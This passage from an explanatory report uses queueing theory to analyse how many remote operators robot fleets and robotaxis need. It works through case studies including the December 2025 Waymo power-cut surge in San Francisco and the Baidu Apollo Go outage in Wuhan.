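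Another OFFSET team, described in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), divided its people into five roles. The commander planned the mission, and a separate operator handled the swarm. The other roles were swarm health engineer, field operations officer and field support. Counting only the commander or the operator would give a misleading ratio of one person to the whole swarm.

One person can supervise such large numbers because a single swarm command can direct many robots. In an Oregon State University account of the trials, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes another method from the programme, in which the user marks on a touchscreen how the swarm should spread out and the software sends this target to every rover. According to *Ergodic Specifications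 for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020), each robot then works out its own movements, so the user does not have to manage them individually.

An operator who takes 90 seconds to give one command to 25 robots spends 3.6 seconds per robot. Helping the same robots individually, at 90 seconds each, would take 37.5 minutes. When a robotaxi requests help at a roadworks site, the answer is usually no use to a car elsewhere, so the number of requests grows with the fleet. A swarm's operator can also leave some failures alone, because the swarm can finish its mission without a few of its robots.

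The interface affects whether people think about the team or about one robot at a time. *HORUS* (2025) compared a mixed-reality interface for robot teams with plain teleoperation. People using the mixed-reality interface tended to send robots to search different areas, while those using teleoperation often worked on one robot after another. Overall workload was almost the same, at 2.43 and 2.48 on a five-point scale.

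### What carries over from older simulations

The old team sizes don't apply directly to today's robots. In the maze experiment, a robot worked for less than a minute before it needed a new destination, mainly because it couldn't choose one for itself. The limit of six robots therefore doesn't apply to robots that rarely need help.

The order in which the problems appeared is more likely to apply to other robots. Robots in the maze spent a substantial share of their time waiting before output levelled off, and this can happen whenever robots share an operator. A company that adds robots until output stops rising will probably have passed the point where waits became long.

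It is harder to say how often today's operators would make mistakes. Most participants in the maze experiment were students, and nobody in the Waterloo study had used a robot-monitoring interface before. Professional operators have more training, but they work for hours, while the experimental sessions lasted minutes. Newer studies don't necessarily fill this gap. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), 20 people supervised a real legged robot outdoors, but a test with one robot can't show what happens as more are added.

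Problems were also unusually common in the experiments. Each robot in the Waterloo videos was faulty about 30% of the time, so participants always had something to look for. When robots rarely fail, operators may be less alert. Hunt and colleagues warn that too little work can harm vigilance, and *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on connected humanoid robots, cites evidence that more automation may encourage complacency. Better robots could therefore reduce operators' workload without helping them catch the remaining failures.

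## How long do robots wait as more are added?

As a team grows, waits lengthen slowly at first and then very quickly, and they are already long when the team is still smaller than its fan-out. Real requests come at irregular times, not evenly spaced as fan-out assumes, so several may arrive together and then none for a while. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, predicts how long robots wait in these conditions.

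### The machine-repair model

Engineers developed the machine-repair model for factory machines that break down and wait for a repairer. In the robot version, each robot works, asks for help, waits until the operator is free, gets help and returns to work. The model is also called a finite-source queue, because requests come only from a fixed number of robots. A waiting robot can't ask again, so new requests arrive more slowly as the queue grows.

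Suppose one operator supervises N robots, with an average neglect time NT and an average interaction time IT. At any moment, n of the robots need help, including the one being helped. Neglect and interaction times are both exponentially distributed, so short times are more common than long ones. A robot that has worked for an hour is also no more likely to need help in the next minute than one that has just started.

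When n robots need help, the other N − n are working, and each asks for help at a rate of 1/NT. The operator completes requests at a rate of 1/IT. Over a long period, the number needing help must rise from n to n + 1 as often as it falls back. If P(n) is the share of time in which exactly n robots need help, then:

P(n + 1) = P(n) × (N − n) × IT/NT

Applying this rule repeatedly, starting from P(0), gives the state probabilities:

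P(n) = P(0) × N!/(N − n)! × (IT/NT)ⁿ

The probabilities from P(0) to P(N) must add up to 1, which fixes P(0). The operator is busy whenever at least one robot needs help, so the utilisation, U, is 1 − P(0).

The average wait follows from Little's law, L = λW. Here L is the average number of items in a system, λ is the rate at which they enter it, and W is the average time each spends there. If the system is the robots' whole cycle, it always contains N robots, and each takes NT + WT + IT to go round, where WT is the wait time. The operator sends robots back to work at a rate of U/IT. So N = (U/IT) × (NT + WT + IT), which rearranges to:

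WT = N × IT/U − NT − IT

In the running example, each robot works alone for an average of 30 minutes and then needs an average of 1.5 minutes of help. With 20 robots, P(0) is 0.159, so utilisation is 84.1%. The average wait for help is 20 × 1.5/0.841 − 30 − 1.5, or about 4.2 minutes. The table gives the results for other team sizes.

| Robots | Utilisation | Average wait | Requests answered at once | Robots working, on average |
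|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46% | 1.0 min | 58% | 9.2 |
| 15 | 67% | 2.1 min | 37% | 13.4 |
| 20 | 84% | 4.2 min | 19% | 16.8 |
| 21 | 87% | 4.8 min | 16% | 17.4 |
| 25 | 95% | 8.0 min | 7% | 19.0 |
| 30 | 99% | 13.9 min | 1% | 19.8 |

A team of 20 robots is below the fan-out of 21, and its operator is free 16% of the time, but a robot waits nearly three times as long for help as the help takes. All the waiting comes from irregular timing, since no robot would wait on a perfect schedule.

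Adding robots beyond 20 gets the company little extra work. The operator can complete 40 requests an hour, and each completed request gives a robot an average of 30 minutes' work, so no more than 20 robots can be working on average. Going from 20 robots to 30 raises the average number working by only three and more than triples the wait.

A simulation based on measured handling times produced a similar curve. In *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, Saephan and Sadler (2025) modelled a remote pilot who makes radio calls to air traffic controllers for several air taxis. The call lengths, which averaged about 14 seconds, came from an experiment with 12 pilots. As the number of simulated aircraft rose from 4 to 12, utilisation rose from 28% to 80% and the average wait rose from 5.8 to 56 seconds. With 6 to 10 aircraft, utilisation stayed between 40%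 and 70%, the range in which earlier research suggests people perform well.

Saephan and Sadler assumed that the pilot switches instantly from one call to the next, which they acknowledge is the best case. Waits become very sensitive to switching time when the operator is nearly always busy. With 12 aircraft, a two-second pause after each call would raise utilisation to about 92% and, by their formula, the average wait to nearly three minutes.

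### Pooling

The ratio is 1:20 whether ten operators supervise 20 robots each or share all 200. With up to ten robots getting help at once, the same model gives an average wait of about 55 seconds for the shared pool, compared with 4.2 minutes for the separate teams.

Separate teams waste operators' time, because one operator can be idle while a colleague has four robots waiting. A pool avoids this, and its queue also moves faster. An operator working alone finishes helping a robot every 90 seconds on average, but when all ten operators in a pool are busy, one of them finishes every nine seconds. A robot with five others waiting ahead of it therefore gets help in about a minute.

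The pool keeps about 185 robots working, compared with 168 in the separate teams. More working robots generate more requests, so the pooled operators are also busier, occupied 93% of the time. That is hard to sustain, and a company might prefer to use part of the benefit to lighten workloads.

Operators aren't always interchangeable, though. Hickert, Yan and Wu (2024), in *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, chose three neighbouring Californian counties for their pooling study partly because operators there would deal with similar driving laws, norms and conditions. An operator who covers distant cities may need longer to understand each street. If this added nine seconds to the average interaction in the pool of ten, the average wait would rise from 55 seconds to about 2.2 minutes. That is still shorter than the wait with separate teams,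 but pooling would lose more than a third of its advantage.

Certification can also limit the sharing of operators. DGITM's *Automated road transport systems* (2025), a working document from the French transport ministry, assumes that a company can't share its remote operators with the control room for its ordinary buses, because French rules require a specific qualification for remote intervention. Waymo also limits sharing by matching requests to certified operators. If only three of ten operators may suggest a path, only those three can help a robot that needs a path suggestion.

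### Erlang C and square-root staffing

Call centres commonly choose their staffing with the Erlang C formula, which A. K. Erlang published in 1917 for telephone exchanges. It gives the probability C that a request has to wait when there are m operators and the load is a. The load is the request rate, λ, divided by the rate at which one operator can complete requests, μ. This equals the average number of operators the work would occupy, so m must be larger than a.

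C = [aᵐ/m! × m/(m − a)] / [Σ aⁱ/i! + aᵐ/m! × m/(m − a)], with the sum running from i = 0 to m − 1

The average wait over all requests is C/(μ × (m − a)). Unlike the machine-repair model, Erlang C assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate however many robots are already waiting. It therefore overstates the wait when operators are close to full capacity. For ten operators and 200 robots, it gives 2.6 minutes, while the machine-repair model gives 55 seconds. With 13 operators, both models give roughly 5 seconds, and their results differ by no more than about a second.

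A simpler rule, called square-root staffing, shows how the number of operators should grow with the fleet:

m = a + β√a

The company needs *a* operators to do the work and another β√*a* to cover random variation, because the number needed at any moment typically varies by about √*a*. A higher β shortens waits. The table shows the number of operators this rule gives for the running example with β = 1, rounded up, and the waits estimated with Erlang C.

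| Robots | Load | Operators | Ratio | Utilisation | Requests that wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.95 | 2 | 1:10 | 48% | 31% | 26 s |
| 200 | 9.5 | 13 | 1:15 | 73% | 22% | 6 s |
| 2,000 | 95 | 105 | 1:19 | 91% | 24% | 2 s |

A company can nearly double its ratio by growing from 20 robots to 2,000, even if the robots and operators get no better. The ratio approaches the fan-out of 21, but operators at that size are almost always busy, so their endurance may limit the ratio before the queue, which is the limit in a small team. If a company kept its operators to 70% utilisation, its ratio could not exceed about 1:15 in a pool of any size.

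### How many operators do the studies recommend?

Academic estimates for automated vehicles range from a few vehicles per operator to several thousand, mainly because they are based on very different request rates. *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2020) used Erlang C to estimate how many operators would be needed if all driving in the United States were automated. The model has 25.3 million vehicles on the road at the daytime peak and 17.7 million at the night-time peak, with operators working 12-hour shifts, four days on and four days off.

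If each vehicle needs help once every 397 hours and each request takes five minutes, Goodall estimates a total of 19,072 operators. At the daytime peak, each operator on duty would cover roughly 4,500 moving vehicles. If vehicles need help once an hour instead, the estimate rises to about 7.2 million operators, with each one on duty at the peak covering about 12 moving vehicles.

The 397 hours comes from Waymo's 2018 record of disengagements, the moments in road tests when the software or a test driver ended automated driving. Goodall used disengagements for lack of a better measure and warned that future vehicles might ask for help more often. Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, reported a disengagement about every 5,200 miles in 2018, but its vehicles later needed a remote intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles in San Francisco, according to a press report cited by Hickert and colleagues.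 These are different events from different years, but a staffing estimate based on disengagements could be hundreds of times too low.

Small fleets need more operators per vehicle. DGITM modelled ten vehicles that each need help once an hour, for three minutes at a time. This would occupy half an operator on average, but DGITM recommends two operators if the service can be down for 1% of its operating time, three for 0.1% and four for 0.01%. Even with one request every ten hours, it recommends two, because French rules require a team of at least two people, so a fleet of ten can't exceed five vehicles per operator.

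Even those numbers may be too low. DGITM describes a service that stops as soon as every operator is busy, since nobody is left to watch the other vehicles, but its results match a looser rule, under which the service stops only when more vehicles need help than there are operators. With two operators, the service would be stopped about 8% of the time under the stricter rule, not 1%. DGITM leaves mental workload out of its model but describes the results as realistic only up to a cognitive limit of five to nine vehicles per operator.

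Hickert and colleagues studied a task that can't wait at all, watching automated cars as they merge on a motorway. They used sensor data from one weekday in August 2018 to simulate traffic at 1,097 merge points in Los Angeles, Orange and San Bernardino counties. A car needed a supervisor only if another vehicle could reach the merge point within the same five seconds. For long-term staffing they used a relative of Erlang C, usually called Erlang B, in which a request that finds everyone busy is lost instead of queued. With k operators, the share of merges left unsupervised is:

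B = (aᵏ/k!) / Σ aⁱ/i!, with the sum running from i = 0 to k

When a quarter of the vehicles in Los Angeles County were automated, the simulated day required at most 32 supervisors at once, compared with 5,067 if each car had its own. On average, 8.1 supervisors were working at a time, so a team sized for the average would have been far too small at the peak. Pooling supervisors across the three counties reduced the staff needed, and the reduction grew as the reliability target rose. But the study left out breaks, pauses between tasks and other human limits, and merging was the only problem it covered.

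Improving reliability takes proportionally fewer extra operators in a very large pool than in a small one. In one of Goodall's cases, tightening the target failure rate from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁹ required 6.3% more operators, whereas tightening it from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ in the French fleet of ten required twice as many.

A single vehicle may also need several people at once. In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) modelled a service in which a car that predicts trouble simulates many possible futures and sends them out as a batch of tasks, each to a different operator. They assumed that each task takes one minute and aimed for demand to exceed capacity only 0.1% of the time. For all peak-hour traffic in the New York area, they recommended 27.1 operators for each task in a batch, or 2,710 operators for batches of 100. For the Phoenix area, they recommended 10.9 per task, or 1,090 for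 batches of 100.

In this model, doubling the batch size doubles the staff needed, but doubling the number of batches less than doubles it because pooling offsets some of the increase. Los Angeles had more than twice the annual mileage of Minneapolis but needed only about 1.8 times as many operators. Daw and colleagues warn that treating a batch as a faster stream of single requests always leads to too few staff. Their own figures may also be low. For New York, a simpler approximation in the same paper gives about 34 operators per task at the 0.1% target.

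Fully remote-driven taxis leave much less room for sharing drivers, because a driver stays with one car for the whole trip. In *Human in the Loop Automation*, Benjaafar, Wang and Yang (2025) modelled ride-hailing with fewer remote drivers than cars and found three regimes, depending on how many cars the service has relative to its workload. The saving comes from cars parked between trips, so N here counts cars in the fleet, not cars that one person drives at once.

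### Why the average wait is a poor target

Some requests wait much longer than the average. With one operator taking requests in order from 20 robots, the average wait is 4.2 minutes, but 19% of requests get help at once and about 11% wait more than ten minutes. Human response times can be similarly uneven. *The Impact of Shared Autonomous Vehicles in Microtransit Systems* (2026) reports that drivers in an Atlanta shuttle pilot took a median of 18 seconds to respond to trip requests, but a few very slow responses raised the average to 43 seconds. In extreme cases, the response took longer than the drive to the passenger.

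A target for the share of requests answered within a set time is more informative. Goodall says call centres typically aim to answer 80% of calls within 20 seconds, and argues that vehicles may need a stricter target because some requests are urgent. Cruise reported that it answered 98% of remote assistance sessions within three seconds, according to a news report cited by Hickert and colleagues. This figure does not show how long the remaining 2% waited.

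Average handling time can mislead in the same way. For one operator with a steady stream of random requests, the average wait is proportional to 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of handling times divided by their average. For exponential times, CV is 1. If 95% of requests take one minute and 5% take 11 minutes, the average handling time is still 1.5 minutes, but the average wait is 56% longer than with exponential times. If every request took exactly 1.5 minutes, the average wait would be half as long as with exponential times.

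Assuming exponential service times can therefore also make waits look longer than they are. The radio calls in Saephan and Sadler's data varied much less in length than their formula assumes. Adjusting for this would reduce the 56-second wait with 12 aircraft to about 32 seconds. The time needed for remote assistance probably varies more than the length of radio calls, since the same pool of operators may handle both a two-second question and a collision.

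Some robots leave the queue before anyone answers. A car may resolve the situation itself, or a truck may time out and pull off the road. If a company counts only the requests its operators answered, it can omit the longest waits, and its average wait may fall as more robots leave the queue.

Robots can also decide not to join the queue. Raeissi and Farinelli (2018), in *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction*, simulated water-monitoring boats that learn when to ask for help. A boat that didn't ask risked a failure, which would take the operator longer to fix. The chance of failure was 90% with a low battery but 20% with a possible loss of connection. Learned policies cut the team's total idle time by up to 68% compared with always joining a first-come, first-served queue. But idle time doesn't measure safety, and a robotaxi failure might endanger someone.

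A waiting robot can also delay others. A car stopped in a narrow street may block the cars behind it, and if those cars belong to the same fleet, they may send requests for help too. The machine-repair model leaves out this effect. Each waiting robot in the model reduces the number of new requests, but a car blocking a street could increase that number.

### Do robots ask for help independently?

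All the waits calculated above assume that robots need help independently of one another. This is the model's most important assumption, because pooling works by averaging out unrelated ups and downs. If 200 robots need help independently, 50 are very unlikely to need it in the same minute, but if they all meet the same problem, that many requests in a minute may be almost certain. A larger pool then produces a larger burst of requests.

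Research on sharing operators often makes this assumption. Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2021) state it explicitly in *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* for their simulated fleet, in which each operator helps one robot at a time. Daw and colleagues allow for simultaneous tasks, but these come from one car's request, not from many cars meeting the same event.

Goodall modeled a sudden emergency by adding a million vehicles to the road at peak times. In the worse case, 57% of requests had to wait, but the average wait was eight seconds. Each added vehicle still generated requests at the normal rate of one every 397 hours, so the test covers heavier traffic but not an event that makes many vehicles need help at once, such as a network failure or a closed district.

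*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) considers what would happen if all the vehicles affected by an emergency needed remote drivers at once. It compares 147,000 requests with Goodall's estimate of 19,072 operators, but that is the whole workforce, and only about 5,600 would be on duty at the daytime peak. At five minutes per request, those on duty would need more than two hours to reach every vehicle.

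## What happens when many robots ask for help at once?

When one event makes many robots need help at once, requests arrive faster than operators can answer them. Robots that normally wait a few seconds can then wait long enough to block a street. This happened to Waymo's cars in San Francisco during a power cut on 20 December 2025. Waymo has since disclosed enough to reconstruct much of that day, but it has not said how many requests its cars sent or how long the cars waited for answers.

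### The San Francisco power cut, hour by hour

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services in the state, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. The timeline combines this filing with the city's records of emergency calls and public complaints in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

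| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | Some traffic lights go dark. Waymo's cars cross these junctions without notable problems. |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters arrive at the substation, find a Waymo blocking traffic and have to move it. |
| About 3 pm | Waymo begins recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power. City dispatchers start calling its hotline for first responders. |
| About 5 pm | Requests to confirm that it is safe to cross rise far above normal, and operators take longer to answer. |
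| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out. A stopped Waymo blocks its route, and it arrives 40 minutes late. |
| 5:32 pm | Firefighters set out for another fire, and a Waymo blocks one of their units. At 5:53 pm a dispatcher is still on hold with Waymo. |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up efforts to park or recall its cars. |
| 6–8 pm | Reports of Waymo problems to the city reach their peak. |
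| Next day | Waymo resumes service, except where the power is still out. |

Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more in the affected area. The commission counts a stop of this length if the car can't proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the cars in the rest. Waymo says the total includes stops unrelated to dark traffic lights, such as waiting behind other vehicles.

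Some accounts have counted each of these stops as a separate car. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, describes "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis stalled", but only 829 were in the area, so each would have stopped nearly twice on average.

The 96% figure is a poor measure of how badly the cars obstructed traffic. A car that blocked a junction for half an hour, received an answer and drove off would count as having driven on by itself. Waymo has not published how long the stops lasted. In January it refused to give regulators even the number of stops, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It disclosed the number three weeks later but still declined, at a city hearing on 2 March, to say how long the cars had obstructed traffic.

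### Emergency crews on hold

At the hearing, Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's Department of Emergency Management, said her staff had called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times. According to SFMTA, the calls totaled 2 hours 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The delays were so long that the mayor contacted Waymo directly, and The Voice of San Francisco reports that he got through almost at once.

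Dispatchers had little time to spare because they received about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day, although most had nothing to do with robotaxis. The city found 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stopped Waymos blocked public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. SFMTA considers these figures too low because its staff prioritized running the service over recording problems.

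Waymo told the hearing that the surge in remote assistance requests had also slowed its hotline responses, which delayed people trying to report stopped cars. The hotline had already failed on 8 June 2025, when there was no citywide power cut. Dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls that day without getting an effective response, and Waymo addressed the problem only after a text from the mayor.

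When nobody at the company can move a car, first responders have to do it. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders moved during the power cut, but the city documented at least four. Carroll told the hearing that her colleagues were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for robotaxis.

### How a cautious rule became a surge

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Sometimes a car also asks an operator to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Unlike with most other requests, the car then waits for a reply.

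Waymo introduced these confirmations early in its deployment "out of an abundance of caution", according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post it published three days after the power cut. The confirmations had worked in smaller power cuts. If one light fails, a few cars ask about it, each waits a few seconds, and the operators hardly notice the extra work. When the lights fail across a third of a city, hundreds of cars may ask, and a car that gets an answer may soon reach another dark light and ask again.

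A larger fleet is more vulnerable to such an event because it usually has less spare capacity for its size. In the staffing example from the queue model, the two operators for 20 robots could just keep up if requests doubled, but the 105 operators for 2,000 robots could not, because they were already busy 91% of the time. About 127 requests would arrive each minute and the operators could answer only 70, so the queue would initially grow by about 57 robots a minute.

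It is unclear exactly how Waymo's operators became overloaded. The company says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If half of those crossings had fallen within one hour and each had required a 30-second answer, they would have kept 29 operators busy. Waymo later reported having about 70 on duty at any time. At two minutes per answer, the same requests would have required 117 operators. The operators were also helping cars in other cities, and some operators may not have been certified for this task.

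Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, suggests another possible cause. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he describes inadequate systems across the industry for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many to answer, and warns that these can make delays spiral. He also noticed that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others. An operator might answer one car's request but be unable to get it moving until someone helps the car in front.

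### Why a larger pool doesn't absorb the surge

Correlated requests undermine the main advantage of pooling. Suppose each of N robots needs help a share p of the time, and ρ is the correlation between any two robots' need for help. If ρ is 0, the robots need help independently, and if it is 1, they all need it at the same moments. The standard deviation, a measure of how far the number needing help typically strays from its average, is:

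standard deviation = √(N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ])

The table shows the results when each robot needs help 5% of the time.

| Robots | Average number needing help | Standard deviation if independent | Standard deviation if ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 2.2 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 6.9 | 49 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 22 | 488 |

If robots need help independently of one another, the variation in demand for help shrinks from 44% of the average to about 4% as the fleet grows. If their needs are even slightly correlated, the variation stays at about 100% of the average however large the fleet becomes, and square-root staffing would leave the company far short of operators.

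Records from ordinary days barely reveal the problem. Suppose that for one hour in every thousand, a citywide event raises the share of robots needing help from 5% to 50%. The long-run average rises only to 5.045%, but during that hour the company needs ten times its usual number of operators.

Pooling operators across cities still helps when the event is local. The 829 cars in the affected area were roughly a quarter of the more than 3,000 that Waymo reported two months later, and operators could in principle help them while other cities were quiet. But pooling can also make passengers elsewhere wait for help because of a power cut in San Francisco, and it does not help when a faulty software update affects every city at once.

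### Koopman's criticism and Waymo's fixes

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune that the event was an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not handle so many cars needing help at once. The cars' software did not appear to have failed, he said. He thought the company should have suspended the service as soon as its cars started having problems, and he asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

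At the hearing, Waymo attributed the delay to its usual practice of letting passengers finish their trips and to the electricity company's overly optimistic estimates of when power would return. But the timing supports Koopman. Firefighters had to move a Waymo at the substation more than three and a half hours before the suspension, and dispatchers began calling the hotline about three hours before it.

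Suspending the service doesn't immediately clear the streets. Cars still have to reach a parking place or depot, possibly through more dark junctions. The city received the most reports in the two hours after the suspension. Suspending the service earlier would have let more cars leave while operators were still answering promptly.

Waymo has since tried to prevent such surges. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars context they had lacked. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the hearing that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company has also added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so that staff can act sooner.

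For this kind of event, asking operators fewer questions probably works better than hiring more operators who would have little to do on most days. But it also removes a human check from many crossings and relies more on one decision about the whole region. If Waymo marked the wrong area, or the cars handled dark junctions badly without confirmation, the mistake could affect many cars at once.

The fix doesn't cover other events that stop many cars. On 4 July 2026, Waymos ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco, as Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*. An operator can't recharge a car remotely. During a storm on 18 November, several cars couldn't get through flooded streets and caused jams, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*.

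Waymo acted earlier in the November storm. It tracked the weather, reduced its fleet in advance, and paused the service at about 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). With fewer cars on the road, a storm can produce fewer requests for help and fewer obstructions, even if the operators and software stay the same.

Waymo also told the March hearing that it had given its hotline staff more training and created a system for prioritising operational problems. It would not disclose its ratio of operators to cars or say when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

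### Wuhan, where more operators might not have helped

Smith points out that if the power cut had also brought down wireless communications, Waymo's operators could not have helped the cars at all. Something similar seems to have happened three months later to Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, in Wuhan, China.

Police in Wuhan began receiving reports of stopped Apollo Go robotaxis at 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Police said in a statement reported by AP (2026) that more than 100 had stopped because of a "system malfunction". Some stopped in the middle lanes of elevated ring roads, where passengers were afraid to get out. Nobody was reported injured, although videos showed other vehicles rear-ending some of the cars.

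City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* describes a passenger surnamed Lu who spent nearly two hours in a car on the Third Ring Road while lorries passed on both sides. He said calls from the back-seat screen kept cutting off. He eventually reached customer service by phone, waited nearly an hour for a promised specialist, and then called the police. Traffic officers arrived with an Apollo Go driver at about 11 pm.

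Another passenger, surnamed Zhou, also reached customer service after a long wait, but nobody came for an hour and a half. Passing traffic police rescued her. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) describes a luckier passenger, whose emergency call connected within seconds and who was able to get out and walk away.

Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thinks the cars probably lost their connection to Baidu's central system, and that their driving software did not itself fail. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reports his view that losing this connection can hinder remote monitoring and intervention. Baidu had still not published the cause of the outage by September, a month after it restarted the service in a few suburban districts. By then China had also imposed and lifted a halt on new robotaxi permits (San Vicente,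 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents*).

If Zhu is right, the two failures needed different remedies. In San Francisco, the cars could drive and communicate with operators, so more operators would have shortened the queue. In Wuhan, more operators could not have moved any cars while the connection was down. The cars needed a backup connection, or software that could take them to the roadside without any connection. According to 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a draft Chinese safety standard would require automated cars to handle unstable communications or failed remote help by themselves.

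Baidu might still have needed more people to answer calls and collect cars. If ten drivers each took half an hour to reach and move a car, clearing 100 cars would take five hours. An operator-to-robot ratio usually leaves out both these drivers and the people who answer passengers' calls, so a company could have enough operators and still leave passengers stranded.

### A wrong answer on an ordinary morning

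Operators can also cause trouble by answering wrongly, and a long queue might encourage them to rush. In January 2026, a Waymo in Austin passed a stopped school bus after an operator gave it a wrong answer, though the error alone doesn't show that the operator was rushing.

According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, at about 7:55 am. Three human drivers passed the bus before the car sent its question to the operator, and a fourth passed before the operator replied. The Waymo then drove past, followed by the driver behind it, bringing the total to six vehicles. The findings do not establish whether the operator saw the other drivers breaking the same law or why the operator answered "No".

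No public evidence links the error to workload. The preliminary findings don't include how many requests the operator had handled that morning, how quickly the operator answered, or whether other cars were waiting. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asks whether the operator had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection delivered outdated information, but it has no evidence that either contributed.

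The Austin school district had reported several similar incidents since the start of the school year, and in December Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. The district's reports suggest a wider problem with how the cars handled school buses, though they don't explain this operator's answer. The NTSB is still investigating, and in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects its final report to take 12 to 24 months.

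## Can software decide which robot gets help first?

Software can choose the order in which operators help waiting robots, a decision known as triage. In simulations, good triage shortens waits considerably, but the few tests with people have had mixed results. Changing the order doesn't give operators any more time, so when one robot waits less, another usually waits more. More ambitious methods also try to reduce operators' work.

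### First come, first served or shortest job first

Suppose four robots that share one operator stop within seconds of each other. Robot A's request arrives first and needs ten minutes of the operator's time, while the others need one to three minutes each.

| Robot | Help needed | Wait if first come, first served | Wait if shortest job first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 min | 0 min | 6 min |
| B | 1 min | 10 min | 0 min |
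| C | 2 min | 11 min | 1 min |
| D | 3 min | 13 min | 3 min |
| Average | 4 min | 8.5 min | 2.5 min |

The operator works for 16 minutes in both cases. With shortest job first, A waits six minutes longer and each of the others waits ten minutes less.

When new requests keep arriving, long ones can wait much longer than this. Suppose 95% of requests take one minute, 5% take 11 minutes, and together they keep one operator busy 80% of the time. With first come, first served, the average wait is 9.3 minutes. Helping the short requests first cuts the average to 4.5 minutes, but the long ones then wait an average of 19 minutes. Mau and Dolan's scheduling rule has the same drawback.

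Long requests can also be the most serious, such as those that follow a collision. Waymo has a separate team for complex cases, so a request about a collision doesn't have to wait behind dozens of quick questions.

A fairer order would take into account the harm each delay does. Smith's rule, published in 1956, divides the harm from a minute's delay by the length of the job and puts the highest result first. If A is blocking a tram, and a minute of its waiting does as much harm as 12 minutes of any other robot's, A scores 12/10 = 1.2. B scores 1 and the others less, so A goes first despite its length. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), which models software agents sharing one person's attention, applies the rule to questions that all take the same time to answer, so the person answers the most important question first.

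To use these rules, the software has to estimate, before anyone has looked at the scene, how long a request will take and how serious the effects of a delay would be. The type of request gives some indication, since checking whether a car is clean is usually quicker than dealing with a crash.

### Robots that decide whether to ask

A robot can also shorten the queue by not joining it, which queueing theorists call balking. In a classic model by Naor, a customer who finds n others in the system joins if:

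R − n × C/μ ≥ 0

R is the value of being served, C is the cost of each minute of waiting, and 1/μ is the average service time. If help is worth ten minutes of a robot's working time and each request takes 1.5 minutes, the robot should join the queue when six or fewer others are ahead of it.

Naor's rule leaves out the risk that a robot will fail if it carries on alone. Raeissi and Farinelli included this risk in their work on water-monitoring boats. Five simulated boats learned when to ask for help by trial and error over more than 4,000 runs. A boat earned a reward for coping alone and a penalty for failing, and the reward for joining the queue shrank as the queue grew.

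Boats that could see the length of the queue earned 56% more reward than boats that couldn't, and their average wait was 40% shorter. They also spent less time idle than boats that always joined a shortest-job-first queue. But problems occurred at 93% of the rate the operator could solve them, and letting boats decline to join the queue probably helps less when the operator has more free time.

A less risky option is for a robot to ask for help and keep working on the problem while it waits, as Waymo's cars do. The agents in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* can also find an answer themselves after asking. Software might therefore give a request lower priority if the robot will probably solve the problem itself within seconds than if it can't.

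Research on when a robot should ask for help doesn't always cover what to do when several robots need the same operator at once. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* leaves that problem to future work.

### Learning from an operator's choices

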